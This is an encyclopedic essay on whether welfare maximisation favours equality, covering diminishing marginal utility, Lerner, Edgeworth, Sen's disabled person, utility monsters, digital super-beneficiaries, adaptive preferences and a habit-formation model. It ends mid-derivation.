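# Welfare maximisation, lasting inequality and the sacrifice of unhappy people

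## What it means to maximise welfare, and why it was expected to favour equality

Welfare maximisation means ranking outcomes by how much welfare they contain, so that the best outcome is the one with the most. The idea is central to utilitarianism, the moral theory that Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Britain, and much of modern economics also depends on it. Bentham's starting point, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, was that a community is a "fictitious body" whose interest is just the sum of its members' interests.

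Total welfare doesn't show how welfare is distributed. Critics have therefore long worried that a society could maximise the total and still leave some people far behind, or sacrifice them for the benefit of the rest. Many utilitarians expected instead that maximising welfare would lead to sharing things out more or less equally.

### The objective

A person's welfare is how well life, or some part of it, goes for that person, and utility is the number that measures it. Economists have not always used "utility" this way. Pigou noted in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951) that some used it for both the satisfaction people get and the strength of their desires, which differ when people misjudge what will satisfy them.

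A welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's welfare into one number. The version at issue here is:

W = Σₜ βᵗ Σᵢ uᵢ(cᵢₜ)

- *W* is the figure by which we rank outcomes.
- *t* counts periods (years, say, or generations), starting from 0.
- *i* runs over the people alive in a period.
- *cᵢₜ* is the amount of goods that person *i* gets in period *t*.
- *uᵢ* is person *i*'s utility function, which turns an amount of goods into an amount of welfare.
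- *β* is the discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 by which welfare one period later is multiplied before it goes into the sum.

If β is 0.9, a unit of welfare two periods from now counts as 0.81 of a unit today, whereas a β of 1 makes welfare count equally at every date. Whether β should be 1 is disputed, and this is discussed later. HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* credits the discounted form to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1937. When outcomes are uncertain, W becomes an expected value, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* states the classical utilitarian view in this form.

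Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, sets out a continuous-time version of the formula and lists several of its assumptions. The formula adds up welfare moment by moment, although a utilitarian would more naturally judge each life as a whole and then add up lives. In practice, economists also give everyone the same utility function. Most of the literature on discounting further assumes that everyone alive at the same time consumes the same amount, a simplification that Greaves calls "by any standards far from innocuous". This assumption rules out inequality within a generation from the start.

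Adding welfare across people also requires a common unit. If we multiply one person's utility numbers by ten and leave everyone else's alone, the allocation with the largest sum will usually change, even though nothing about anybody's life has changed. Sidgwick accepted in *Methods of Ethics* that if pleasures and pains are not comparable in quantity, trying to make their sum as great as possible is "a mathematical absurdity". Any objection to comparing welfare between people is therefore also an objection to maximising total welfare.

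The scale also needs a zero, at least when the number of people can change. The usual choice, as Greaves notes in *Population axiology*, is the threshold at which a life becomes worth living, which is the neutral level for a whole life. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* counts a part of a life as neutral if the life has the same welfare with it as without it. By that test, continuing to live is neither good nor bad for someone if the remaining time would leave the welfare of their whole life unchanged.

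The zero matters because there are two ways to extend the rule to populations of different sizes. The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare, and the average view ranks them by welfare per person. Greaves writes the total as the number of people multiplied by their average welfare, so the two views always agree when the population is fixed. They can disagree when its size varies. If five people at welfare 30 are added to ten people at welfare 50, the total rises from 500 to 650 but the average falls from 50 to 43.3. Sidgwick saw this conflict and favoured the total view. The rest of this section keeps the population fixed, so the choice between the views makes no difference.

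### Why identical people should get equal shares

The case for equality starts from diminishing marginal utility, which means that each further unit of a good adds less welfare than the one before. For example, let a person's welfare be u = √c, where c is the number of units of goods they have. Someone with 1 unit has welfare 1, someone with 4 units has welfare 2, and someone with 9 units has welfare 3. Suppose two people have this utility function and there are 100 units to divide between them.

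| Division of goods | Welfare of each person | Sum of welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 7.07 and 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 70 / 30 | 8.37 and 5.48 | 13.84 |
| 90 / 10 | 9.49 and 3.16 | 12.65 |
| 100 / 0 | 10 and 0 | 10 |

A single transfer explains the pattern. If one unit moves from the richer person to the poorer at 90/10, the richer person loses √90 − √89, about 0.05, and the poorer person gains √11 − √10, about 0.15. The sum rises, so 90/10 cannot be the best division. The same reasoning applies to any unequal division that a transfer can make more equal. It stops applying only at 50/50, where the giver would lose more than the receiver would gain from a transfer in either direction. Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* states the general principle that moving income from a relatively rich person to a relatively poor one "of similar temperament" must increase total satisfaction.

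Adding more periods changes little by itself. The factor βᵗ multiplies everyone's welfare in period t equally, so it does not affect which division of that period's goods maximises welfare. This assumes that what people get today changes neither their utility functions nor the stock of goods tomorrow.

Maximising welfare strictly requires that the last unit of goods add the same welfare whoever receives it. Sen, in *Equality of What?*, discusses this in terms of dividing a cake, and notes that on one interpretation equal marginal utility is the equal treatment of everyone's interests. If people are assumed to be identical, equal marginal utility also brings equal goods and equal welfare, but those two equalities come from that assumption rather than from maximisation.

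### Bentham, Sidgwick and Lerner

In *Pannomial Fragments*, Bentham argued that each extra "particle" of wealth brings some happiness, but less than the last. He doubted that ten thousand times the wealth would in general bring even twice the happiness. Taking £1 a year from someone with £100,000 and giving it to someone with £10 therefore increases total happiness. Bentham also claimed that taking £1 from someone with £100,000 and giving it to someone with £99,999 reduces the total. This second claim does not follow from diminishing marginal utility, because the transfer merely swaps the two incomes and would leave the total unchanged for identical people. Presumably Bentham was also counting the pain of losing something.

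Bentham thought that if only these immediate effects mattered, a legislator should move wealth from the richest downwards until fortunes were equal, or so nearly equal that the difference was not worth calculating. But he thought the indirect effects reversed this conclusion. A government known to be levelling fortunes would alarm everyone with property, and people who could not expect to keep what they earned would stop working. He settled for something much milder, a society with many small steps between the poorest and the richest.

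Many distributions of happiness have the same total, and the utilitarian formula does not rank them. Sidgwick used equality to choose between them. Even if exact ties are rare, he argued, our estimates are so rough that we shall often see no difference between two totals. He cited Bentham's formula "everybody to count for one, and nobody for more than one", and held that it is reasonable to treat people alike where there is no apparent reason to treat them differently. Sidgwick's principle concerns equality of happiness, whereas Bentham's argument concerned equality of wealth. It applies only when we can detect no difference in the total.

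The most ingenious of the three arguments is Abba Lerner's, from *The Economics of Control* (1944). Lerner allowed that people may differ in how much satisfaction they get from income, and assumed that nobody can find out who gets more. Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, called the resulting proof "interesting and elegant". Suppose one person's utility from income c is √c and the other's is 2√c, but we cannot tell which is which. An equal split of 100 units gives a total utility of 21.21 for certain. A 90/10 split gives 22.14 if the larger share goes to the person who benefits more, and 15.81 if it goes to the other. With even odds, the average is 18.97. A departure from equality is as likely to raise the total as to lower it, but the possible loss is larger than the possible gain.

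What Lerner's argument equalises is income. In the example the equal split leaves one person with welfare 7.07 and the other with 14.14.

Critics mostly attacked the assumption of even odds. As Stewart (2021) recounts in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, the economist Ian Little objected that "from complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow", and Johannes de Villiers Graaff said much the same. Amartya Sen and others proved that equal division also gives the best worst case (21.21 against 15.81 in the example above), a result that avoids this objection because it needs no probabilities. Stewart tries a third approach and represents ignorance by the set of all possible probabilities. Equal division is then permissible under a fairly wide range of decision rules, but some of those rules also permit distributions that look very unjust.

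Friedman (1947), in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, repaired the proof in another way. Assume that income is statistically unrelated to people's capacity for enjoying it. Sort people, in thought, into classes with identical utility functions. Average income is then the same in every class, and within a class the transfer argument applies, since a dollar moved from a richer member to a poorer one raises the sum. Equalise every class and the whole society is equal. The repaired proof still needs four other assumptions:

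- satisfactions are comparable between people, and we can add them;
- each person's satisfaction depends only on that person's own income;
- marginal utility diminishes;
- the total income available does not depend on how we divide it.

Lerner knew that the last of these is false, and conceded that some equality would have to be given up to preserve incentives. Friedman suggested that changing who holds resources, for example through public spending on training or a tax on inheritance, may harm production less than redistributing income directly.

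### Two complaints

Galanis and Veneziani (2020), in *Behavioural utilitarianism and distributive justice*, separate two objections that people often run together.

The *indifference* complaint is that the sum does not depend on how welfare is distributed. Two people at welfare levels (10, 10) have a total of 20, and so do two people at (19, 1), so a utilitarian has no fundamental reason to prefer the first pair. Diminishing marginal utility does not answer this complaint, because it describes how much welfare people get from additional goods, and these numbers already measure welfare. If welfare is the square root of goods consumed (u = √c), the pair (10, 10) takes 200 units of goods and the pair (19, 1) takes 362. Someone dividing a fixed 200 units between these two people could therefore not face this tie, but it can arise whenever both outcomes are available.

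MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023), in *The Equality Objection*, think much of the objection's appeal comes from treating welfare as if it were goods. Their example compares 1,000 people at welfare 45 with 500 people at 80 and 500 at 20. The unequal outcome has the larger total, 50,000 to 45,000, but many people still prefer the equal one. Following the psychologist Joshua Greene, they suggest that because we are used to counting things like money and apples, we unconsciously treat the step from 45 to 80 as worth less per unit than the step from 20 to 45. This may well be part of the explanation, but it doesn't show that someone who clearly distinguishes welfare from goods must give up the preference for equality. Sidgwick's tie-breaker helps only a little, since it would favour (10, 10) over (19, 1) but not over (19, 2).

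The *generation* complaint is more serious in practice, because pursuing the largest sum can create inequality of both goods and welfare where there was none. The standard reply is that people are similar enough, and marginal utility falls fast enough, for the best distribution to be roughly equal. Friedman pointed out how much this reply depends on Lerner's assumption that we don't know people's capacities for satisfaction. Suppose someone invents a way to measure them, and a hundred Americans turn out to be such efficient "pleasure machines" that maximising the sum requires giving each of them ten thousand times the income of the next most efficient person. Friedman asked whether Lerner would accept that as the ideal division. Friedman himself thought the example counted against maximising total satisfaction, and suggested that equality had been the more fundamental aim.

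### Is utilitarianism a form of egalitarianism?

*Utilitarianism Is a Form of Egalitarianism* (Venkatesh, 2025), published in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, makes the boldest recent case for the other side. Venkatesh concedes the complaint that utilitarians are indifferent to how a fixed sum of welfare is spread, but argues that egalitarians should be indifferent to it too.

Venkatesh argues for this with a story. A wealthy and powerful man has migraines so bad that his life goes worse than that of the woman who cleans his office, who has a thousandth of his wealth but good health and a happy family. If equality of welfare were what mattered, it would be in one way an improvement to cut her wages and let him keep the difference. Most of us recoil from this, partly because we care about equality. Venkatesh argues that the concern all egalitarians share is with the distribution of wealth, whether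 for its own sake or for its effects. The story is a good one, but someone who believes in equal welfare can answer that the pay cut would be better in one respect and much worse in others. Venkatesh grants that the story is not conclusive.

Utilitarians have two reasons to share the concern with wealth. One is diminishing marginal utility, which surveys of life satisfaction and studies of health generally support within countries. The other is that being poorer than those around you is bad for you whatever your absolute income, because it exposes you to domination, low status and stress. Some evidence suggests that relative poverty harms the poor more than relative wealth benefits the rich. If so, a redistribution could raise total welfare even if it made everybody poorer in money terms, which a rule of maximising the wealth of the poorest would not allow. However, comparisons between countries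 find no consistent link between inequality and reported well-being. Venkatesh puts more weight on studies within single countries, where cultural differences in how people answer surveys matter less.

An obvious objection is that these reasons are contingent, and that the need for incentives can outweigh them. Venkatesh replies that every plausible egalitarian theory faces the same objection. John Rawls's difference principle permits inequalities that benefit the worst off. Martin O'Neill's "non-intrinsic egalitarianism" condemns unequal wealth because it tends to produce servility and domination, which is also a contingent claim. The facts supporting the utilitarian also seem more fundamental than the facts about incentives. We can imagine people who work hard without unequal pay, but it is harder to imagine people who gain more from champagne and caviar than from no longer being malnourished.

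This answers the generation complaint reasonably well for wealth, provided people's utility functions are broadly alike. The nineteenth-century utilitarian economist Francis Edgeworth thought they were not. He held that the sexes and classes differ in their capacity for happiness, and used the same objective to defend the privilege "of birth, of talent and of the male sex". Venkatesh is probably right that modern data undermine Edgeworth's claim, but the formula for W does not rule it out by itself.

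## Unequal ability to turn goods into welfare

Edgeworth believed that people get different amounts of welfare from the same goods. If he was right, the transfer argument for equal shares becomes an argument for unequal ones, and the person who gets less is the one who was already worse off when shares were equal.

### Dividing 100 units between unequal people

Suppose A and B have 100 units of goods to share. A's welfare from *c* units is 2√c and B's is √c, so A gets twice as much welfare as B from the same amount.

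| Division (A / B) | A's welfare | B's welfare | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 14.14 | 7.07 | 21.21 |
| 70 / 30 | 16.73 | 5.48 | 22.21 |
| 80 / 20 | 17.89 | 4.47 | 22.36 |
| 90 / 10 | 18.97 | 3.16 | 22.14 |
| 100 / 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The sum is largest at 80/20. Moving there from an equal split raises the total by about 5%, and B loses about 37%.

To get the general rule, write each person's welfare as kᵢ√cᵢ, where kᵢ is that person's efficiency in turning goods into welfare. A small further unit then adds kᵢ/(2√cᵢ). As before, this must be equal for everyone at the best division. Calling the common value λ and solving for the amount of goods gives:

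cᵢ = kᵢ² / (4λ²)

Since λ is the same for everyone, each person's share is proportional to the square of their efficiency. A is twice as efficient as B and so gets four times as much. Welfare at the best division is also proportional to kᵢ², so A has four times B's welfare, compared with twice as much under an equal split. Friedman's "pleasure machines", with ten thousand times anyone else's income, would need to be only a hundred times as efficient as everyone else.

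The square comes from the square root in the utility function. More generally, if marginal utility is k/c^η, where η measures how quickly it falls, each person's best share is proportional to k^(1/η). The example has η = ½, while η = 1 gives a best division of 67/33 and η = 2 gives 59/41. The best division becomes more equal as η rises, but A still gets more in every case.

Lerner argued that an equal split is the best bet when nobody knows who gets more welfare from income. That argument no longer helps B once we know that A is the efficient one, because an 80/20 split then gives 22.36 for certain, against 21.21 for an equal split. The argument also weakens well before we reach certainty. If we think there is a probability *p* that A is the efficient one, the expected efficiencies are 1 + *p* for A and 2 − *p* for B, and the best shares are proportional to the squares of those. The best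 split is equal at even odds, 57/43 at 60% confidence and 75/25 at 90%. Any evidence about who is more efficient therefore favours some inequality, and Lerner's case for equality weakens as we get better at measuring welfare.

### Sen's disabled person

Sen gave this problem its best-known form. He compares a "pleasure-wizard" with a person who, because of a disability, gets half as much utility from any given income. He objects that maximising the sum of utility makes the disabled person "doubly worse off".

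Suppose both people start with 50 units of goods and get welfare of 2√c from c units, so each has welfare of 14.14. B then becomes disabled, which halves B's welfare from any amount of goods and so lowers it to 7.07. Redividing the goods to maximise total welfare takes away 30 of B's 50 units and lowers B's welfare further, to 4.47.

Sen did not claim that this happens to everyone with a disability. A person can have less welfare at every level of income and still gain more from extra income. Suppose a disabled person must spend 20 units on equipment before any other spending does them good, so that their welfare is √(c − 20), while the other person's is √c. Total welfare is then highest when the disabled person gets 60 units and the other person gets 40, which leaves both at 6.32. Many real disabilities are probably like this, at least in part. Sen's objection concerns people who have less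 welfare at a given income and also gain less from extra income, whom the utilitarian objective does nothing to protect.

"Utility" here describes how well people's lives go. Someone could rescale the numbers so that a unit of the disabled person's utility stood for greater moral importance, and then maximise the sum, but that would build the answer into the choice of units.

In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), Sen proposed a formal condition for such cases, the Weak Equity Axiom. If one person has less welfare than another at every level of income, the best division of a fixed total must give that person more income. In the example, B would have to get more than 50 units. Sen later conceded that this was "unnecessarily demanding" as a basis for rejecting utilitarianism, and credited the philosopher James Griffin with a telling critique. The problem is clear if B's efficiency is reduced from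 1 to 0.01, because the axiom still requires giving B more than half the goods. Compared with giving A everything, this would lower A's welfare by almost 6 units and raise B's by about 0.07.

Sen's objection doesn't need the axiom. It needs only the claim that how badly off someone is matters, as well as how much they would gain from more goods. A utilitarian might reply that our sympathies come from ordinary cases, in which helping disabled people does a lot of good, and so mislead us about this unusual one. That may explain the intuition, but it is a weak argument for cutting B's income. Sen pointed out that Rawls's difference principle has a similar problem. It measures advantage by goods such as income, so it would give B neither more nor less because of the disability.

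### Edgeworth on capacity for happiness

Edgeworth drew much the same conclusion as Sen about a century earlier, and approved of it. He made the argument in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), which he reprinted with small changes in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). He defined a person as having a greater capacity for happiness if they get more pleasure from any given amount of "means" (chiefly wealth) and also more from any given addition to it. Sen's pleasure-wizard has both of these advantages.

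Edgeworth imagined giving everyone just enough to reach the zero-point of happiness and then handing out the rest in small increments. The first increments go to the people with the highest capacity for pleasure. As they get richer, their marginal pleasure falls until the next class down would gain more, and that class starts to receive a share. The result is equality between people of equal capacity, but in general "the more capable of pleasure shall have more means and more pleasure". The words "and more pleasure" are not in the 1879 version, but they are correct for the square-root example, where the efficient person gets more means and more pleasure.

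Edgeworth added that if having nothing means infinite pain, then in a famine even people who differ in their ability to turn goods into welfare should get equal shares. In the square-root example, having nothing means only welfare 0, so the split stays at 80/20 however little there is. Edgeworth also argued that the people most capable of work should do so much more of it that they end up more tired than everyone else. Since he thought the two capacities generally go together, his aristocracy would have both more goods and more fatigue than other people.

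His proposals about population were much harsher. Edgeworth assumed that replacing any set of parents with an equal number of more capable ones would make later generations happier. He concluded that everyone above a certain capacity should have as many children as possible and everyone below it should have none. To soften this for those not selected, he cited Francis Galton's idea that "the weak" might find refuge in celibate monasteries, and suggested that some could emigrate to an "unprogressive country" where their prospect of happiness might be close to zero. He warned against sacrificing the present generation for later ones unless the science was as certain and the political order as secure as possible.

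Edgeworth then considered the least favoured class, and could not rule out that their lives would be worse than neutral. He thought the happiness of some of the lower classes might have to give way to that of the higher. He was confident only that the lowest level would be above starvation, partly because starving people do no work and partly because the pleasures of the rich could not outweigh such privation. He admitted that in practice society could not push people below neutral, but his reasons were that misery causes political instability and that only comfort restrains the poor from having too many children.

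He applied the same reasoning to politics. Until someone could measure pleasure scientifically, he wrote, the principle that every man and every woman counts for one "should be very cautiously applied". He preferred giving extra votes to people with greater capacity for happiness.

The weak part of this argument is its evidence about people. Edgeworth argued that the higher pleasures are on the whole the most pleasant, so the people most apt to enjoy them are the most capable of happiness, and that this capacity rises with evolution. The earlier socialist writer William Thompson had objected that differences in capacity come from education. Edgeworth thought nobody would still say so given what was known about heredity, though he conceded that some of his applications depended on "supposed, rather than ascertained" differences. Baccini (2025) argues that Edgeworth's anti-egalitarian conclusions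 did not come from an abstract principle of justice, and stresses that he inferred people's capacities from their supposed place in the evolutionary order. That seems right, but it is not very reassuring. We can easily reject Edgeworth's claims about women and the working class, but anyone who accepts his objective would still have to accept unequal shares wherever real differences in capacity turned up.

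### The utility monster

Robert Nozick took unequal capacity to its limit in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains enormously more welfare from any sacrifice by other people than they lose. We can set out the argument as follows:

1. We ought always to do whatever produces the largest sum of welfare.
2. There could be a being that gains more from every sacrifice by others than they lose.
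3. If there were such a being, the largest sum would require sacrificing everyone else to it.
4. Sacrificing everyone else to it would be wrong.
5. So it is false that we ought always to do whatever produces the largest sum.

In *Negative Utility Monsters* (2021), Chappell sets aside the complaints that the case demands too much of us and that it violates people's rights, since many other examples raise them too. This case is distinctive because a single individual's interests outweigh everyone else's.

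If a being of efficiency *k* shares the world's goods with 8 billion people of efficiency 1, and all have square-root utility, welfare maximisation gives it half of everything only when k² reaches 8 billion, which makes *k* about 89,000. Its welfare would then be 8 billion times that of any one person. It would still never get everything, because the first few goods add so much to the life of someone who has none. Nozick's monster therefore has to escape diminishing marginal utility more or less completely. Dourado's *Building a better utility monster* describes it as a creature with *increasing* marginal utility, though its marginal utility would only need to stay above everyone else's.

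The philosopher Derek Parfit replied that we cannot really imagine such a being, since its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as the best human life. The figures above support this. But our inability to imagine such a being is only weak evidence that it is impossible. It is better evidence that our reaction to the case is unreliable, so it casts doubt mainly on the claim that the sacrifice would be wrong. Parfit's reply also doesn't apply to Sen's example of the disabled person, because we can easily imagine one person getting twice as much welfare from an income as another.

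A stronger version of this reply holds that there is an upper limit to how well any life can go. Suppose the limit is 100 and the monster starts at the neutral level. Its maximum gain of 100 could justify taking everything from two people at welfare 50, but not from a third. Chappell supports such a limit by arguing that it would be foolish to give up a guaranteed fifty more good years for an equal chance of a hundred or instant death. The reason may be that our most important projects fit into a normal lifespan, so further years are only a minor bonus. This is plausible, but someone who merely disliked gambling with their life would make the same choice.

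A limit on individual welfare leaves the 80/20 split in place for people well below the limit, and it does not restrict how much welfare a large number of beings can have between them. A limit also seems much less plausible for suffering. Parfit thought there could be no limit to the badness of suffering added up over time, and Chappell uses this point to construct a different monster.

The "negative utility monster" lives for an immensely long time, cannot die, and suffers terribly at every moment. Suppose nobody yet owns some resources, and the amount that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of torture. Maximising total welfare means giving the monster all of them. Chappell thinks this is very plausibly right, and most people would probably agree. Chappell then supposes that people already own the resources and will die if they lose them, in a world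 where humanity is about to end anyway. The utilitarian verdict is less obvious in this case, but Chappell still finds it defensible, and suspects critics of favouring whoever initially holds the goods.

This answers the complaint that one individual should never outweigh everybody else, and does so well, but it addresses the problem of inequality less well because the negative monster is both the worst-off being and the one that gains most. In its case, concern for the worst off and concern for total welfare recommend the same thing. The two concerns conflict in Nozick's and Sen's cases.

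Chappell partly accepts this, and suggests that Nozick's monster example may just rely on the prioritarian idea that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. If so, it is not a separate objection to utilitarianism. The prioritarian objection remains, but prioritarianism may face a similar problem. Chappell cites Theron Pummer's example of a being so badly off that, on the prioritarian view, the slightest relief to it would justify great harm to everyone else.

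One can also accept Nozick's conclusion. Barta (2024), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, distinguishes several kinds of utility monster and judges that some are probably acceptable while others really are monstrous. According to Dourado, the standard reply is that no such creature exists, so utilitarians can accept the result without practical harm. This reply does little to help a theory that is supposed to cover every possible case, and it assumes that nobody will create a utility monster.

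### Digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that people might do just that. They find the word "monster" potentially offensive and prefer "super-beneficiary", meaning a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The argument assumes that minds running on computers could have welfare.

They list nine ways in which digital minds might surpass us. Some would need less energy than we do. If the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a human, and so experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

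Its pleasures might be stronger too. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution favoured intense pains more strongly than intense pleasures, because an animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers need not copy this imbalance. And if welfare consists in getting what you want, they could design a mind whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist. Some readers will reject that theory of welfare because of this example, but the nine routes rely on different theories, so some would remain.

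The ability to copy minds has the largest effect on total welfare. A single mind eventually gains less from each additional good, but a million copies can each have a modest budget, so total welfare can keep growing in proportion to resources. Humans then lose the protection they had in the square-root example. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate a single individual whose welfare outweighs ours with a crowd whose combined welfare does. The distinction is fair, since many people who would never sacrifice humanity to a utility monster do think that numbers count. But someone maximising total welfare would have to give up the resources in either case.

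Shulman and Bostrom say that on a simple utilitarian view, assuming everyone complies, we ought to hand over all resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once we are no longer useful. They instead prefer a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. On the total view, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because they expect digital minds to make the world so rich. They say the harder problem is making such a bargain last when one side vastly outnumbers the other.

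AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, attacks both the argument and the compromise. It contends that many influential people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, and that the compromise leaves humans living "in a terrarium". It predicts that utilitarians forced to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs. The evidence for this prediction is thin, consisting largely of personal and professional ties to the effective altruism movement and one researcher's estimate that roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept human extinction because they expect AI to be morally better than we are. The commentary concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. It argues more convincingly that nobody can control the future precisely enough to guarantee humans their 0.01%, so a person who wants both human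 survival and nearly maximal welfare may have to risk one for the other.

The commentary instead proposes "Eigenism", the view that each of us should weight the welfare of others by how closely connected they are to us. Shulman and Bostrom had already considered a principle of this kind and noticed the problem that we may come to have closer ties with digital advisers and assistants than with human strangers on the other side of the world.

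### When more goods leave someone worse off

So far the amount to be shared has mostly been fixed. We might at least hope that nobody would lose if it grew, a condition called resource monotonicity in the theory of fair division. The 80/20 example satisfies it, because B gets a fifth of whatever there is. In general, when there is a single divisible good and everyone's marginal utility diminishes, maximising the sum of utilities never makes anyone worse off as the amount of the good grows.

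This can change if someone's marginal utility rises as they receive more, as it might for a medical treatment that does little good until the patient has had most of the course. Suppose B's welfare is *c*, while A's is c²/10. Total welfare is then always highest when one person gets everything. With 8 units, B should get them all, since that produces 8 units of welfare and giving them to A would produce only 6.4. With 12 units, A should get them all, since that produces 14.4 rather than 12. The four extra units reduce B's welfare from 8 to 0, so B would have good reason to destroy them.

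With two kinds of goods, the condition can fail even without increasing marginal utility. Let welfare be the number of meals a person eats. Each of A's meals takes 1 unit of rice and 2 of beans, and each of B's takes 2 of rice and 1 of beans. With 12 units of each ingredient, the largest total is eight meals, four for each person. If 12 more units of beans are added, rice becomes the scarce ingredient, and each of B's meals uses as much rice as two of A's. The largest total is then twelve meals, all for A, so the extra beans reduce B's share from four meals to none.

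## People who have grown used to having more or less

A person's ability to turn goods into welfare, which the previous section treated as fixed, also depends on what they are used to. Someone who has always been poor may be content with very little, while someone who has always been rich may be miserable on an income that most people would envy. If we measure welfare by satisfaction, past inequality therefore affects which distribution has the largest total welfare.

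### Learning to want little

In the fable, a starving fox cannot reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1983) called preferences "adaptive" when people, like the fox, adjust what they want to what they think they can get. He thought such preferences were a problem for utilitarians. On their view, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't make him worse off, since he doesn't want them. But he doesn't want them only because he expects not to get them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

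Elster's definition concerns only how a preference arises. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, he thought the process was an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something unattainable, and he made no assumption about what is objectively good for people.

Sen (1985) did make such an assumption. In *The Standard of Living*, he imagined someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied with their lot because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. He thought it incredible that this person is doing well just because they are happy. Measuring the strength of people's desires instead would not help, because downtrodden people often do not dare to desire much. Their lack of desire may show only "an absence of hope, and a fear of inevitable disappointment". Some economists had doubted that we can compare different people's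 desires at all. Sen thought that we can, but that the comparison is biased against people who have learned to expect little.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, held that anyone who defends universal norms has to distinguish among the things people actually desire. In her view, satisfying preferences that poverty and oppression have deformed does not make a person's life go better. Breakey points out that this objection differs from Elster's, which was that adaptive preferences are not autonomous. The difference matters for measurement because a preference that is not autonomous can still be for something good.

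Adapting to circumstances is often sensible. Elster began his chapter with the prayer for the serenity to accept what we cannot change, and someone who gives up on becoming a concert pianist and comes to love teaching is probably not deluded. Many deprived people also have not stopped wanting more. A woman who takes a dangerous job because the alternatives are worse may still very much want a safe one, and a measure based on what she would choose from a wider range of options would detect this. This reply supports measuring welfare by desires more than measuring it by contentment, and it fails for anyone who really has stopped wanting more.

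### Expensive tastes

The same process works in the other direction. In *What Is Equality?*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1981) described a wealthy man writing his will. One of his children is blind, another is a playboy with expensive tastes, and a third is a poet with humble needs. To give them equal welfare, he must leave more to the blind child, which seems right, but also more to the playboy. Dworkin thought most people would deny that someone with champagne tastes deserves more money than someone who is happy with beer, and he used this to argue for equality of resources rather than welfare.

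Dworkin was attacking equal welfare, and maximising the sum of welfare can treat expensive tastes differently. If a taste for luxury halves the satisfaction someone gets from any amount of goods, maximising the sum gives them less, as it did with Sen's disabled person. But a taste can also act like a fixed cost, so that the first £20,000 a year only prevents misery and pleasure begins after that. The sum is then largest when the person with the expensive taste gets more, as with the disabled person who had to buy equipment, because the calculation is the same whether someone needs champagne or a wheelchair.

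One way to distinguish them is to ask whether people are responsible for their tastes. In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (1989) recounts Dworkin's example of Louis, who has schooled himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs. Both would refuse Louis extra money, Dworkin because egalitarians do not pay for expensive tastes and Cohen because Louis chose this one. They disagree about Paul, who loves photography but cannot afford it, and has always hated fishing, which he could afford. Cohen, unlike Dworkin, would subsidise Paul's photography, because Paul could not help his preferences.

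Upbringing makes this harder, since nobody chooses the household they grow up in. Prospect's *Sovereign Virtue*, a review of Dworkin's later book of that name, credits Sen with observing that men generally grow up expecting more from life than women do, and so need more resources to be equally satisfied. The men's expensive tastes and the women's modest ones both come from an unequal upbringing, so a policy that aimed at equal satisfaction would give the men more because they already had more.

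Cohen's answer suits habits well. Someone who could not have avoided a disadvantage but could now overcome it can ask for help in overcoming it, but not for permanent compensation, unless overcoming it would cost more than the compensation. On this view, a person raised in luxury might have a claim to a larger share while they get used to living on less. The next model gives a very similar result without relying on responsibility.

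### A model of habit

Galanis and Veneziani ask what happens when a utilitarian planner takes over a society with a history of inequality. In every period there is the same fixed amount of a good to share. Person *i*'s utility in period *t* is:

u(cᵢₜ − αrᵢₜ)

Here *c* is the amount of goods the person gets now and *r* is their reference point, meaning the amount they are used to. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how much habit matters. The function *u* is the same for everyone and has diminishing marginal utility. Habits then change according to:

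rᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = λcᵢₜ + (1 − λ)rᵢₜ

λ is the speed of adjustment. If it is 1, people are used to whatever they had in the last period, and if it is close to 0, what they are used to hardly changes. A period can be a year in the life of the same people, or it can be a generation in a family, with *r* then representing upbringing. The planner divides the goods to maximise the discounted sum of everyone's utility over all periods.

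Galanis and Veneziani solve this with dynamic programming, but a shorter method also works. Suppose there are 100 units of goods per period and, as the model assumes, the initial reference points also add up to 100.

1. Each new reference point is a weighted average of *c* and *r*. Both add up to 100 across the population, so the reference points always add up to 100.
2. The quantities c − αr therefore add up to 100(1 − α) in every period, however the planner divides the goods.
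3. Since everyone has the same *u*, with diminishing marginal utility, the best way to divide this fixed total is equally. This is the transfer argument again, applied to c − αr instead of to goods.
4. The planner can achieve this equal division in every period, whatever happened earlier, so there is never a reason to give up utility now for utility later.

At the optimum, then, c − αr is the same for everybody. It follows that the difference in goods between any two people is α times the difference in their reference points. Putting this into the rule for habits gives:

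rᵢ,ₜ₊₁ − rⱼ,ₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ + αλ)(rᵢₜ − rⱼₜ)

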